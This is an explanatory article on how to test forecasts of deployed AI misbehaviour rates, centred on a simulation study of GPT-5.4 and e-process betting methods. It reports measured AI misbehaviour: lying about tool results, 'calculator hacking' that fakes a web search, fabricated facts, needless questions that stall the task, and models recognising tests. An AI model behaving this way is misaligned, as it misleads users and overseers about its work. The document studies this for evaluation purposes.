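1. The researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
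3. An older model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions.
4. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour becomes the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After the release, the same checks on the new model's real conversations show how often the misbehaviour occurs.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual content and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as fabricating facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The sample contains about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with the models.

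Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, and detecting this might change its behaviour. The researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify the model's transcripts as tests or real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of standard test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, this rate and two related measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real conversations.

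### Two baselines and three hypotheses

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were outcome-blinded, meaning the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, retrospectively.

The first baseline, "no change", forecasts that each misbehaviour will be as common as in the previous model. The second comes from OpenAI's older Challenging Prompts evaluations, which use real prompts that had already made a model misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. To convert them into estimates for ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the logarithms of the two rates in three earlier models. This baseline exists for only nine of the harmful-content categories.

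The researchers registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts better than "no change". This was the primary hypothesis.
- The simulation forecasts better than the Challenging Prompts estimates.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

For the first two, they scored each forecast p against the realised rate r with a version of the logarithmic score,

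$$-r\log p-(1-r)\log(1-p),$$

where lower is better. The score is proper, and it penalises a given proportional error more heavily when the behaviour is common.

They then applied a *sign-flip test*. If neither forecast is better, each category's score difference is equally likely to favour either one, so its sign can be reversed. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of these combinations in which the average difference favours the simulation at least as strongly as it did in the real data.

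This reasoning treats the categories as independent, although all the forecasts concern one model and come from one simulation. Eight of the eleven harmful-content forecasts were too low and two were too high, which suggests a shared cause. The p-values are therefore less reliable than they would be if the categories were independent.

### Eleven categories out of twenty

The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which gives no support to the primary hypothesis. The table shows six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

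| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate more than tripled. Its forecast for fabricated facts was poor enough to offset this, and it would have had the better average without that category.

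The largest proportional error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. This happened at 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, because the errors persisted when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. They estimate that a perfect replica of the real setting would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold, and say they have since fixed the suspected cause. They made this diagnosis after seeing the outcomes, so it still needs a test on a later release.

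The study also reports that the simulation beat a "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison is biased towards the simulation. It includes only the categories that changed most, which nobody could have identified before the release, and those are where the "no change" forecast did worst, because its error is exactly the size of the change.

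Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change".

The simulation beat the Challenging Prompts estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Nearly all of its net advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In the last two, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts, so the fitted lines gave forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 per 100,000, while the realised rates were 11.4 and 4.6. The Challenging Prompts estimates were the easier of the two baselines to beat, since "no change" would have beaten them by almost as much as the simulation did over the same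 nine categories.

Someone deciding whether to release a model may only want to know which problems will get worse. Among harmful-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed were ties, because neither model gave an unsafe reply. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. But for GPT-5.4 alone, both methods were right in 7 of 9 cases, so the simulation's whole lead comes from the releases that the researchers studied in retrospect.

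### One comparison, three p-values

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a website that time-stamps research plans. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, but they also say their measurements began on 12 March, seven days after the release, which implies a release on 5 March. Time zone differences may explain the discrepancy, and the forecasts preceded the measured conversations either way.

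After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day. During the analysis they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting them made that baseline harder to beat. They had also entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" prediction look much worse than it was.

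| Stage | p-value against "no change" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| Revised, outcome-blinded forecasts filed on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.0059 |
| Errors corrected after the team had seen the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In the second column, 69 of the 512 sign combinations were at least as favourable as the real one in the first stage, 3 in the second and 24 in the third. The March forecasts have the cleanest timing, but their result is not significant. The April result looks strong only because of an error in the baseline. The final result uses the correct numbers, but the researchers chose them after seeing the outcomes and say the result should not be called confirmatory. It was also the secondary comparison, and the primary one had failed.

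The corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers made them to get a better result. Correcting a baseline error moved the p-value from 0.0059 to 0.047, which shows how much a small record depends on each input. An anytime-valid test would not have solved this problem, because its guarantee does not cover changes made to the forecasts or the data after the outcomes are known.

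### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Testing the third hypothesis required a search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's conversations, which found none. A behaviour at the threshold rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of behaviour, the total risk of missing one would still be below 5%.

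This calculation assumes that the automated search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is one retrospective success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed that their search of simulated conversations would have found it before release.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish such forecasts in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and later add the actual rates. Outsiders could also keep a record. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, significantly better than chance.

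### Eleven predictions without probabilities

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, examined how 49 models talk to people who want emotional support. Language model judges scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on qualities such as *advice restraint*, which means not offering solutions to someone who only wants a listener. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them give too much advice. On 25 May 2026, they recorded 11 predictions about future models to test this idea. They kept the list themselves rather than filing it with an outside registry. They promised to report every outcome in the final version of the paper, but the June 2026 version contains none.

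The list would be hard to use as evidence of forecasting skill even with the outcomes. It gives ranges but no probabilities, so a scoring rule cannot grade most of it. In one entry, the predicted score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on advice restraint is between 6.8 and 8.2, but the prediction counts as wrong only if the score is below 6.5 or above 8.5. The previous version scored 8.44, so if the new version scored the same, the prediction would be neither right nor wrong. Another entry gives one range if the developer continues its usual training and a higher one if it trains the model not to flatter users, so someone has to decide afterwards which condition applied.

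Some of the predictions also concern models that had already been released. One is for the score of GPT-5.5, which had come out a month earlier and which the researchers were already using to play the user in their test conversations. Two others, comparing DeepSeek-V4 with V3.2 and GLM-5 with GLM-4.5, count as wrong if advice restraint does not fall. The same paper reports that advice restraint rose by 0.30 from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Flash and by 1.66 from GLM-4.5-Air to GLM-5. Unless the predictions refer to other versions, the paper already contains evidence against both.

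Huang and colleagues report the results for ten earlier hypotheses, which they wrote down before scoring the relevant data. The evidence supported two, partly supported one and contradicted six, and one was postponed. They describe six failures in ten as "what a calibrated procedure should look like", but they had not stated the probabilities needed to assess calibration.

Other research teams also keep private registers, which makes it difficult to prove that a prediction came before its result. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) lists 107 predictions, with verdicts, about safety monitors that stay the same while the model they monitor changes. Two predictions that held were each added to the project's files in the same update as the result, so the files do not show which came first. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points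 of collective truth-finding* (2026) includes a prediction about groups of language models that the team recorded on 23 August, before running the main experiment. The team stored a digital fingerprint of the file, but only in its own records. A fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since the fingerprint was computed, but to prove the date to a sceptic, someone outside the team needs to hold a copy.

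### Committing before the model exists

Researchers can avoid most doubts about timing by committing publicly before a model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use language models to label data, where a researcher could otherwise reword the instructions or change the settings until the labels support the desired conclusion. The researcher registers the complete analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released.

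The researchers tried the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by humans. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, in which the second day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers used 11 combinations of instructions and settings. They counted a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

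Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model, six days later. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false result with GPT-5.4, the previous model, six did not produce one with Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, most of which came out before the registration, 74% of the false results in the review task and 73% in the diary task disappeared with the next model.

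Many of the false results may have disappeared by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 100 diary pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. About 69% of such false results would therefore disappear on the next attempt, close to the 73% observed. The results are therefore only weak evidence that carefully tuned instructions fail to transfer between models. Grok 4.20 also produced false results with 4 of the 15 combinations that had given none with GPT-5.4. The protocol is still useful because a fresh test exposes lucky results as well as tuned ones.

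The wait for a new release is also short. Someone who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next release from the four developers in the study.

### Anytime-valid tests of the models themselves

Several groups applied e-processes to AI evaluation in 2026, but they tested the models and not the people or methods that predict them.

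Leaderboards rank models by their average score on a fixed set of questions, and each update adds another chance of wrongly naming a model as the best. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models repeatedly on question sets including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and in 9 of 20 runs the ranking differed from the one based on all 20 runs.

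Gao and colleagues declare one model better than another only when the evidence passes a threshold that allows for every pair on the leaderboard, which limits the chance of ever declaring a false advantage. The null hypothesis concerns the average over all questions, so the stakes must not favour questions that suit one model, as they favoured Sundays in the train example. They therefore fix the stake for each group of questions in proportion to its share of the total. On GSM8K, the method settled 41 of the 45 comparisons after two runs.

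Other methods estimate one model's score with as few questions as possible. *CELEUS* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with rules for choosing informative questions, and reached a target precision with 54–62% fewer questions than rival methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) comes closer to testing a forecaster, because it uses older models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. However, it uses these predictions only to choose questions and bets, and does not assess the predictor's accuracy. Poor predictions make the confidence sequence narrow more slowly, but its guarantee still holds. In some of the paper's experiments, choosing questions at random worked better than the more elaborate rules.

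*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy improved, worsened or changed by a negligible amount. Each question's outcome Y is +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome θ is the change in accuracy. Before testing, the developer chooses a tolerance δ, such as two percentage points.

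The method runs four betting games at once, against the claims θ ≤ δ, θ ≥ −δ, θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ. A win in the first game shows that the model improved, and a win in the second shows that it worsened. Calling the change negligible requires wins in both the third and the fourth, so a short record is not enough for that verdict, as in the reversed test of calibration. Whatever the true value of θ, a wrong verdict requires a win against one of two true claims, so the capital in a game must reach 40 before it counts as a win, to keep the total risk below 5%.

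Human checks of the answers are expensive, so another language model first predicts the outcome of every question. People then check a sample, and each check gives the estimate

$$Z=\mu+\frac{Y-m}{r},$$

where μ is the average prediction, m is the prediction for the checked question, and r is how often the method selects that question compared with random sampling. It seems sensible to skip questions on which the predicting model is confident. But if the prediction is close to +1, the outcome is −1 and the method selects such questions a tenth as often as usual, the estimate moves by nearly −20. The bettor must be able to survive that result, so every stake has to be tiny. Zhou and colleagues instead select each question at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. A standard rule that minimises the variance of the estimate needed more human checks as the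 predicting model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses an e-process to decide when a system that keeps revising its own answer should stop and deliver it.

In all of these methods, the null hypothesis concerns a model's performance or output, so none of them tests a claim about a forecaster, such as that it predicts the model's behaviour no better than a forecast of "no change". In the three studies that did record predictions, Williams and colleagues calculated ordinary p-values for a single release, Huang and colleagues set ranges for success and failure, and Thomas and colleagues used fixed cut-offs. None of them ran an e-process on a predictor of AI behaviour, although the rates Williams and colleagues published are detailed enough for someone else to compute one.

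## How can evidence be carried from one model release to the next?

The rates that Williams and colleagues published are enough for a rough version of the missing calculation. Their paper lists whether the simulation predicted a rise or a fall in each of nine categories of harmful content for three releases, and which way the rate in real conversations then moved. Each prediction comes from comparing the simulated rates for the new model and the one before it. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 9 categories for GPT-5.1, 6 for GPT-5.2 and 7 for GPT-5.4.

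Take as the null hypothesis that each call has at most an even chance of being right, given everything known before the release. An analyst who treats the 27 calls as 27 rounds of the betting game, with a stake of 0.4 on each, finishes with a capital of

$$1.4^{20}\times 0.6^{7}\approx 23.$$

The nine calls about one model are not nine separate rounds, so that figure is wrong even though it is past the threshold of 20. The ordinary p-value of 0.0096 for 20 correct out of 27 looks just as convincing but is wrong for the same reason.

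### Nine calls that resolve together

In the betting game, the bettor can multiply factors only if each one is fair given the earlier results. The calls about one model all resolve at the same time, and a single cause can decide many of them. For example, stricter safety training could lower all nine rates, and a more suspicious grader could raise them all.

A guesser could toss one coin before each release and predict either nine rises or nine falls. If the nine rates move together, the guesser gets all nine calls right half the time. When that happens, multiplying the factors gives 1.4⁹, or 20.7, so one lucky toss is enough to claim skill at the 5% level. The simulation also made a uniform prediction for GPT-5.2, a fall in all nine categories, and six of the rates fell.

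The analyst can avoid the problem by treating each release as one round and averaging the nine factors. Chugg and colleagues note that the data in one round of the game can be a whole batch. With h correct calls out of nine and a stake of λ on each, the factor for the release is

$$1+\lambda\,\frac{h-(9-h)}{9}.$$

This factor is fair because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, no matter how strongly the forecasts depend on each other. The analyst can then multiply the factors for successive releases, provided each set of forecasts is filed after the previous set has been scored.

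| Release | Correct calls | Factor at a stake of 0.4 | Factor at full stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| All three, multiplied | 20 of 27 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The capital has shrunk from 23 to 1.7, or to 3.2 for a bettor who stakes everything each time. Staking everything is less risky here than with single calls, because the bettor loses everything only if all nine calls are wrong.

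### The most that one release can show

One release of up-or-down calls can at most double the capital, whatever formula the test uses. Suppose all nine calls are right together half the time and all wrong together otherwise. The null hypothesis allows this, because each call still has an even chance of being right. A test that multiplied the capital by more than 2 after a perfect release would then have an expected factor above 1, so it would not be valid.

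A similar argument covers imperfect scores. Suppose that with probability 9/14 exactly seven calls are right, with every set of seven equally likely, and that otherwise none are. Each call is then right with probability 9/14 × 7/9, which is again 1/2. So no valid test that treats the nine calls alike can return more than 14/9, or 1.56, for seven correct calls. The average at full stake reaches this limit, and it reaches the corresponding limit for every other score from five to nine.

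*The only admissible way of merging e-values* (2024) extends Vovk and Wang's result on averaging to rules that treat the e-values unequally. If nothing is assumed about how the e-values depend on each other, every valid rule is either a weighted average or no better than one. The average may include a constant 1, which represents money the bettor doesn't bet.

At this rate, a record takes a long time to become convincing. Four perfect releases bring the capital to 16, so it takes five to reach 20. A forecaster who always gets seven of nine right needs seven releases at full stake and 15 at a stake of 0.4. OpenAI released the three models in the study within about seven months of GPT-5. At that pace, seven releases would take about 16 months, and 15 releases nearly three years.

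### Only one release was a real test

Williams and colleagues analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. A research team that already has the outcomes can unintentionally fit the many small choices in its forecasting method to them, such as whether to simulate one reply or several. With only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which were made blind to the outcomes, the capital is 1.2, or 1.6 at full stake, which is almost no evidence.

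Even that figure is generous. The registered hypotheses concerned the accuracy of the predicted rates, not their direction, and nobody had fixed a stake.

The case for preferring the simulation to OpenAI's older Challenging Prompts evaluations is weaker still, since those evaluations also scored seven of nine for GPT-5.4. The two methods disagreed in four categories, and each was right in two. A bettor who backed the simulation against the older evaluations in those four would have broken even at any stake. One of the older method's two misses was a tie, on extremism. If a tie counts as no bet instead of a miss, betting at full stake earns 1.67 with the older evaluations and 1.56 with the simulation.

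An even chance may also be too easy a baseline. A rate that was unusually high in one measurement, partly by luck, tends to be lower in the next, so someone who knew nothing about the new models could have predicted that every rate would reverse its last movement. That rule would have got 6 of 9 calls right for GPT-5.2 and 5 of 9 for GPT-5.4, while the simulation got 6 and 7. Its total of 11 out of 18 is weak evidence, because such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but a test should include it among the baselines from the start.

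Some of the forecasts were also inherently close to coin flips. The simulation's forecast of less violent content from GPT-5.2 counts as a miss because the rate rose from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. With samples of about 200,000 conversations, each rate amounts to roughly 23 cases.

### A protocol for the next release

A developer or an outside group could start a proper record with the next model. The following steps would let readers assess the record's evidence at any time.

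1. *Register the forecasts.* Before the release, file them with an outside registry that time-stamps them. For each category, state the probability that the rate will rise and the exact comparison that will settle the question.
2. *Register the baseline.* Give its probability for each category too. It should use whatever is free to anyone, including the previous rates and the older evaluations.
3. *Register the bets.* State the stake, the weight of each category in the average, and how ties and very small changes will count.
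4. *Register the grading.* Name the grading model and its version, and include its instructions, the sample size and the dates of the conversations to be graded.
5. *Freeze all of this.* Nobody who can change the forecasts or the grading should see any outcomes until the measurement period is over.
6. *Score and multiply.* Work out the factor for every category, including the embarrassing ones. Average the factors with the registered weights, and multiply the capital from the previous release by the result.
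7. *Publish the current capital.* List every factor that went into it, along with any forecasts that are still waiting for outcomes. Then choose the next stake, using everything learned so far, and return to the first step.

When the forecaster gives probabilities instead of plain calls, the factor for each category comes from the bet on the difference between the forecaster's score and the baseline's. These bets test the strong null that the baseline is at least as good as the forecaster in every release.

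The scores depend on which comparison the first step uses. The simulation's calls compared two simulated rates and scored 7, 6 and 7. Comparing the forecast with the previous model's real rate, which is at least as natural, would have given 8, 5 and 7. The total is the same, and the final capital at a stake of 0.4 would still have been about 1.7. But an analyst who was free to choose between the comparisons after each release could have claimed 8, 6 and 7.

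The dates matter because rates drift even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. They graded GPT-5.4's conversations from the second and third weeks after release, while their samples for earlier models cover four weeks to three months. A prediction could be judged right or wrong depending on which weeks the analyst compares.

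Ramdas and Wang offer a default rule for choosing the stake that does not require guessing the forecaster's skill. The bettor stakes nothing on the first release, then on each later release uses the stake that would have grown the capital fastest over the releases so far. On the three releases above, the bettor stakes nothing on the first and everything on the second and third, finishing with 1.33 × 1.56, or 2.1. Capping the stake slightly below the full amount protects the bettor from losing all their capital on one terrible release.

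The weights can also depend on anything known in advance, such as the size of the predicted change. It seems sensible to ignore calls where the simulation predicts almost no change. Betting only on predicted changes of at least 1.5-fold would have left five calls for GPT-5.1, all correct; three for GPT-5.2, one correct; and four for GPT-5.4, all correct. At full stake, the capital would have been 2 × 0.67 × 2, or 2.7, a little less than equal weights would have given.

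### Forecasts that overlap

The protocol is simplest when each release is scored before forecasts for the next are due, but developers don't always leave enough time between releases. The samples for GPT-5.1 begin on 12 November 2025 and those for GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If the measurement period had ended three weeks after release, a team would have had eight days to grade GPT-5.1 and register forecasts for GPT-5.2. A team that needed longer would have had to register its GPT-5.2 forecasts without knowing how its GPT-5.1 forecasts had done.

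Multiplying the two factors is unsafe when the same event can decide both calls. Suppose a forecaster makes one call about each of two models, with a stake of 0.4, so that each factor is 1.4 if the call is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. A shift in what users ask for makes both calls right half the time and both wrong half the time. The product is then either 1.96 or 0.36, which averages 1.16, whereas a fair bet would average 1. Each call had an even chance of being right when the forecaster filed it, but once the first came out right, the second was certain to be right too.

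If overlaps are rare, the analyst can treat the two releases as one large round and average all their factors. If overlaps are constant, the analyst can run several separate games, as Henzi and Ziegel did for five-day rain forecasts. With two games, one bets on the odd-numbered releases and the other on the even-numbered ones. Within each game, each set of forecasts then comes after the previous set has been scored, and the analyst averages the two capitals. This slows the test. At full stake, a forecaster who always gets seven of nine right needs 14 releases to bring the average to 20, twice as many as without overlap.

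*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* explains that the average of the games is an e-value on any date fixed in advance but is not an e-process, because someone can decide when to publish while some bets are pending. Suppose the two calls above belong to separate games. If the first call is right, the publisher waits for the second and announces 1.4. If the first is wrong, the publisher immediately announces an average of 0.8, with the second game still at its starting capital of 1. The expected value of the announcement is 1.1, even though the forecaster has no skill.

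There are several ways to repair this, and the best choice depends on what the publisher wants to report:

- The publisher can stop at any time but must wait for the pending forecasts and include them. In the example, the bad result becomes 0.6 and the expectation returns to 1.
- Someone who cannot wait can count every pending bet as lost. Henzi and Ziegel's stopping rule has the same logic, since it rejects only if the capital would stay above the threshold however the pending outcomes turned out. At a stake of 0.4, each pending release costs its own game at most 40% of its capital. At full stake it costs everything.
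- A team that wants only a verdict at a fixed level can average the *peaks* of the h games and divide by e × log h, where e is 2.718. With three games the divisor is about 3, so the average peak has to reach 60. Grob and colleagues describe the same correction for inflation forecasts, where a horizon of 12 months requires a divisor of 6.8.
- A team that wants a running figure anyone may quote can apply an adjuster to each game's peak and then average the results. With the adjuster √y/2, peaks of 16, 9 and 4 become 2, 1.5 and 1, for an average of 1.5.

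The last method substantially reduces the measured evidence, but *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* reports that, in a simulation with three games, it gave consistently higher values than the only earlier way of getting a true e-process from overlapping forecasts. For a public record of AI forecasts, counting pending bets as lost is probably the most practical choice, because it needs no new formula and readers can see the figure recover when the outcomes arrive.

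### Cancelled releases and new methods

If a developer cancels a model before anyone outside has used it, there are no outcomes, so the factor for that release is 1, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is called off. Henzi and Ziegel likewise set the factor to 1 whenever a condition known at the time of forecasting excludes a case. The developer may cancel because of the forecasts, which would be a good use of them, but the record then covers only the models that looked safe enough to release.

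A model withdrawn after release is harder to handle. The developer may have pulled it because some misbehaviour was far more common than predicted, and then returning the stakes would erase a failed forecast. The registration should specify that a forecast stands once real users have the model, and that the analyst will score it on whatever conversations exist. If there are too few, counting the bet as lost is harsh but safe. The registration should also identify which version of the model the forecasts cover. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the forecaster needs a deadline for filing again if the version changes.

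A forecaster can change methods between releases without restarting the capital, because the null hypothesis concerns the calls, and under it no method of making them gives the bettor an advantage. The next forecasts from Williams and colleagues, for example, would come from a repaired simulation, and the running capital would then be evidence about the team's forecasts as a whole. A reader who cares only about the new method can start a second account at 1 on the day of the change. The team should announce that account before the next outcomes arrive, because anyone who picks the most flattering starting point in hindsight is again choosing when to read the record.

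Revising forecasts for a model that has already been released is riskier. The April forecasts for GPT-5.4 came almost four weeks after the measurement period had ended, and readers have only the team's word that nobody had looked at the results. A registry can prove when a forecast was filed but not what its authors had seen. A cautious protocol would score the forecasts filed before the release. It could also put half the money on the original forecasts and half on the revised ones, if the team announces this split in the first filing.

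### New graders and corrected mistakes

The grading model will eventually change too. OpenAI changed some of its graders after publishing its first results for GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute that model's rates on the Challenging Prompts to make them comparable with later ones. A forecast that a rate will rise or fall compares two measurements, and the same grader has to produce both. When a grader changes, the analyst should run the new one on the previous model's conversations before registering the next forecasts. The factors already multiplied into the capital should stay as they are, because regrading old releases would mean settling bets again after everyone knows their results.

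Mistakes are harder to plan for, and Williams and colleagues found theirs only after seeing the outcomes. In the protocol, the analyst can commit in advance to calculating the release's factor both with and without any late correction and using the lower one. If either version is a valid e-value, the lower one is too, so nobody has to judge whether the correction was made in good faith. The analyst should publish both versions.

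### Pooling several developers

Combining forecasts from several developers would give faster answers because it would cover more releases. Chugg and colleagues describe research groups that analyse successive batches of data and multiply their e-values, with each group free to use the earlier results in designing its analysis. AI developers could do the same with their forecasts. If three of them each released models at the pace in the OpenAI study, and each always got seven of nine calls right, their joint capital would pass 20 at full stake after about five months instead of 16.

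Factors from different developers can be multiplied if each developer registers its forecasts after the previous developer's have been scored. Results for models released in the same month may share a cause even if their developers are unconnected. For example, an election could increase hateful conversations on every service, and developers who use the same grading model would share its mistakes. The factors for models released together should be averaged for that round, or their developers should be put in separate games.

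Every developer also has to join before the outcomes it forecasts are known and stay in the pool if its forecasts go badly. Pooled evidence counts against the claim that *none* of the developers can beat the baseline. One very good forecaster could produce all of that evidence, so each developer needs its own account as well.

### What would make the evidence grow faster

A forecaster needs many more releases to reach 20 if we make no assumption about dependence. The next table gives the approximate number if each call has a 70% chance of being right.

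| How the nine calls behave | How the analyst combines them | Stake | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Multiply | 0.4 | 4 |
| Independent | Average | Nearly full | 10 |
| All right or all wrong together | Average | 0.4 | 36 |

The stake also has to account for dependence between the calls. Three in ten releases are bad, and if the calls in a release are either all correct or all wrong, a bettor who stakes everything loses it all at the first bad one.

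Multiplying the results of the nine calls assumes that the rates move independently. The calls themselves need not be independent, because the forecaster fixes them beforehand. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, whatever the others did, even nine identical calls would be nine separate fair bets. Past releases give this assumption some support. Five of the nine rates rose and four fell with GPT-5.1, three rose and six fell with GPT-5.2, and six rose and three fell with GPT-5.4. Nine coin tosses would usually split about as evenly.

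But multiplying is dangerous even if the rates move together only occasionally. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a release moves all nine in the same direction, and that otherwise they move independently. A guesser who flips one coin for all nine then has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a single release, which is the entire allowance for false claims. An analyst would need to see 29 releases without such a movement to rule out a one-in-ten chance with 95% confidence, and the slower method would have produced a result by then.

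Weekly rates would provide more data for such a check. An analyst could see whether the categories tend to rise and fall in the same weeks, especially after a change to the model's instructions or to the grader. If they do, multiplying is clearly wrong. Even if they don't, the weekly rates can't rule out that a new round of training could move them all, because ordinary weeks don't include one.

A compromise is to average the e-values within groups of related categories and multiply the averages across groups. The nine categories could form three groups: the two sexual ones, hate with harassment, and the five that concern violence, wrongdoing, extremism and self-harm. At full stake, the three releases would then give a capital of 15.4 instead of 3.2. Almost all of the increase comes from assuming that the groups are independent, which the record cannot yet confirm. Ramdas and Wang also allow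 multiplication when e-values are negatively dependent, which roughly means that they are no more likely to be low together than independent ones. But the e-values for harmful behaviours with a common cause are more likely to rise and fall together.

Betting on predictions that are unlikely under the null can build evidence faster, without any assumption about dependence. A release of up-or-down calls can at most double the capital because each call has an even chance under the null. If the null gives a prediction one chance in ten, a successful bet on it can return up to ten times the stake. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 4 of the 18 changes in harmful-content rates (22%) were increases of at least twofold, so a fair bet at those odds returns 4.5 times the stake. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast that only one of all 20 rates, lying about tools, would at least double from its previous real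 value, and that rate more than tripled. A registered bet of the whole capital on that forecast would have multiplied the capital by 4.5, compared with 4 for two perfect releases of up-or-down calls.

Nobody registered such a bet, and the odds are uncertain because all four earlier doublings came with GPT-5.1 and none of the nine categories was a form of dishonesty. A careful baseline might put the chance at one in three, which would cut the payout to 3. The bettor would also have to hold some money back, since bold predictions fail more often. Still, a forecaster who expects a particular behaviour to become much more common can gain far more evidence by saying so before the release than by predicting nine small rises and falls.

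## What can strong evidence from a record still not establish?

Suppose a forecaster's capital has reached 60 against a sensible baseline. If every bet was fixed in advance and counted, this is strong evidence against the null hypothesis, no matter who chose the day to look. But the reader may have found this forecaster by scanning a list of twenty, or some predictions may be missing. The forecaster's skill may also have lapsed last month, or the next question may be unlike any in the record. Anytime validity solves none of these problems, although each has a partial remedy.

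### The best of twenty

If each of 20 independent guessers has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an evidence value of 20, the chance that at least one of them does could be as high as 64%. A reader who follows 20 forecasters and quotes the one with a value of 60 has picked the most flattering record, and the limit for a single forecaster doesn't account for that choice.

If one of 20 forecasters has a capital of about 60 and the other 19 have lost nearly everything, the average capital is 3. That average is a valid e-value against the claim that none of the 20 has skill, but it is weak evidence. To name a particular forecaster as skilled while keeping the chance of naming anyone wrongly below 5%, the reader has to multiply the usual threshold of 20 by the number of forecasters, which raises it to 400.

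That threshold is harsh if several of the forecasters are good. A common alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unskilled forecasters among those the reader names. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a rule for this called e-BH. The reader names the largest group of k forecasters who each have capital of at least 400/k. One forecaster alone still needs 400, but four need only 100 each, so capitals of 150, 120, 110 and 105 would put all four on the list.

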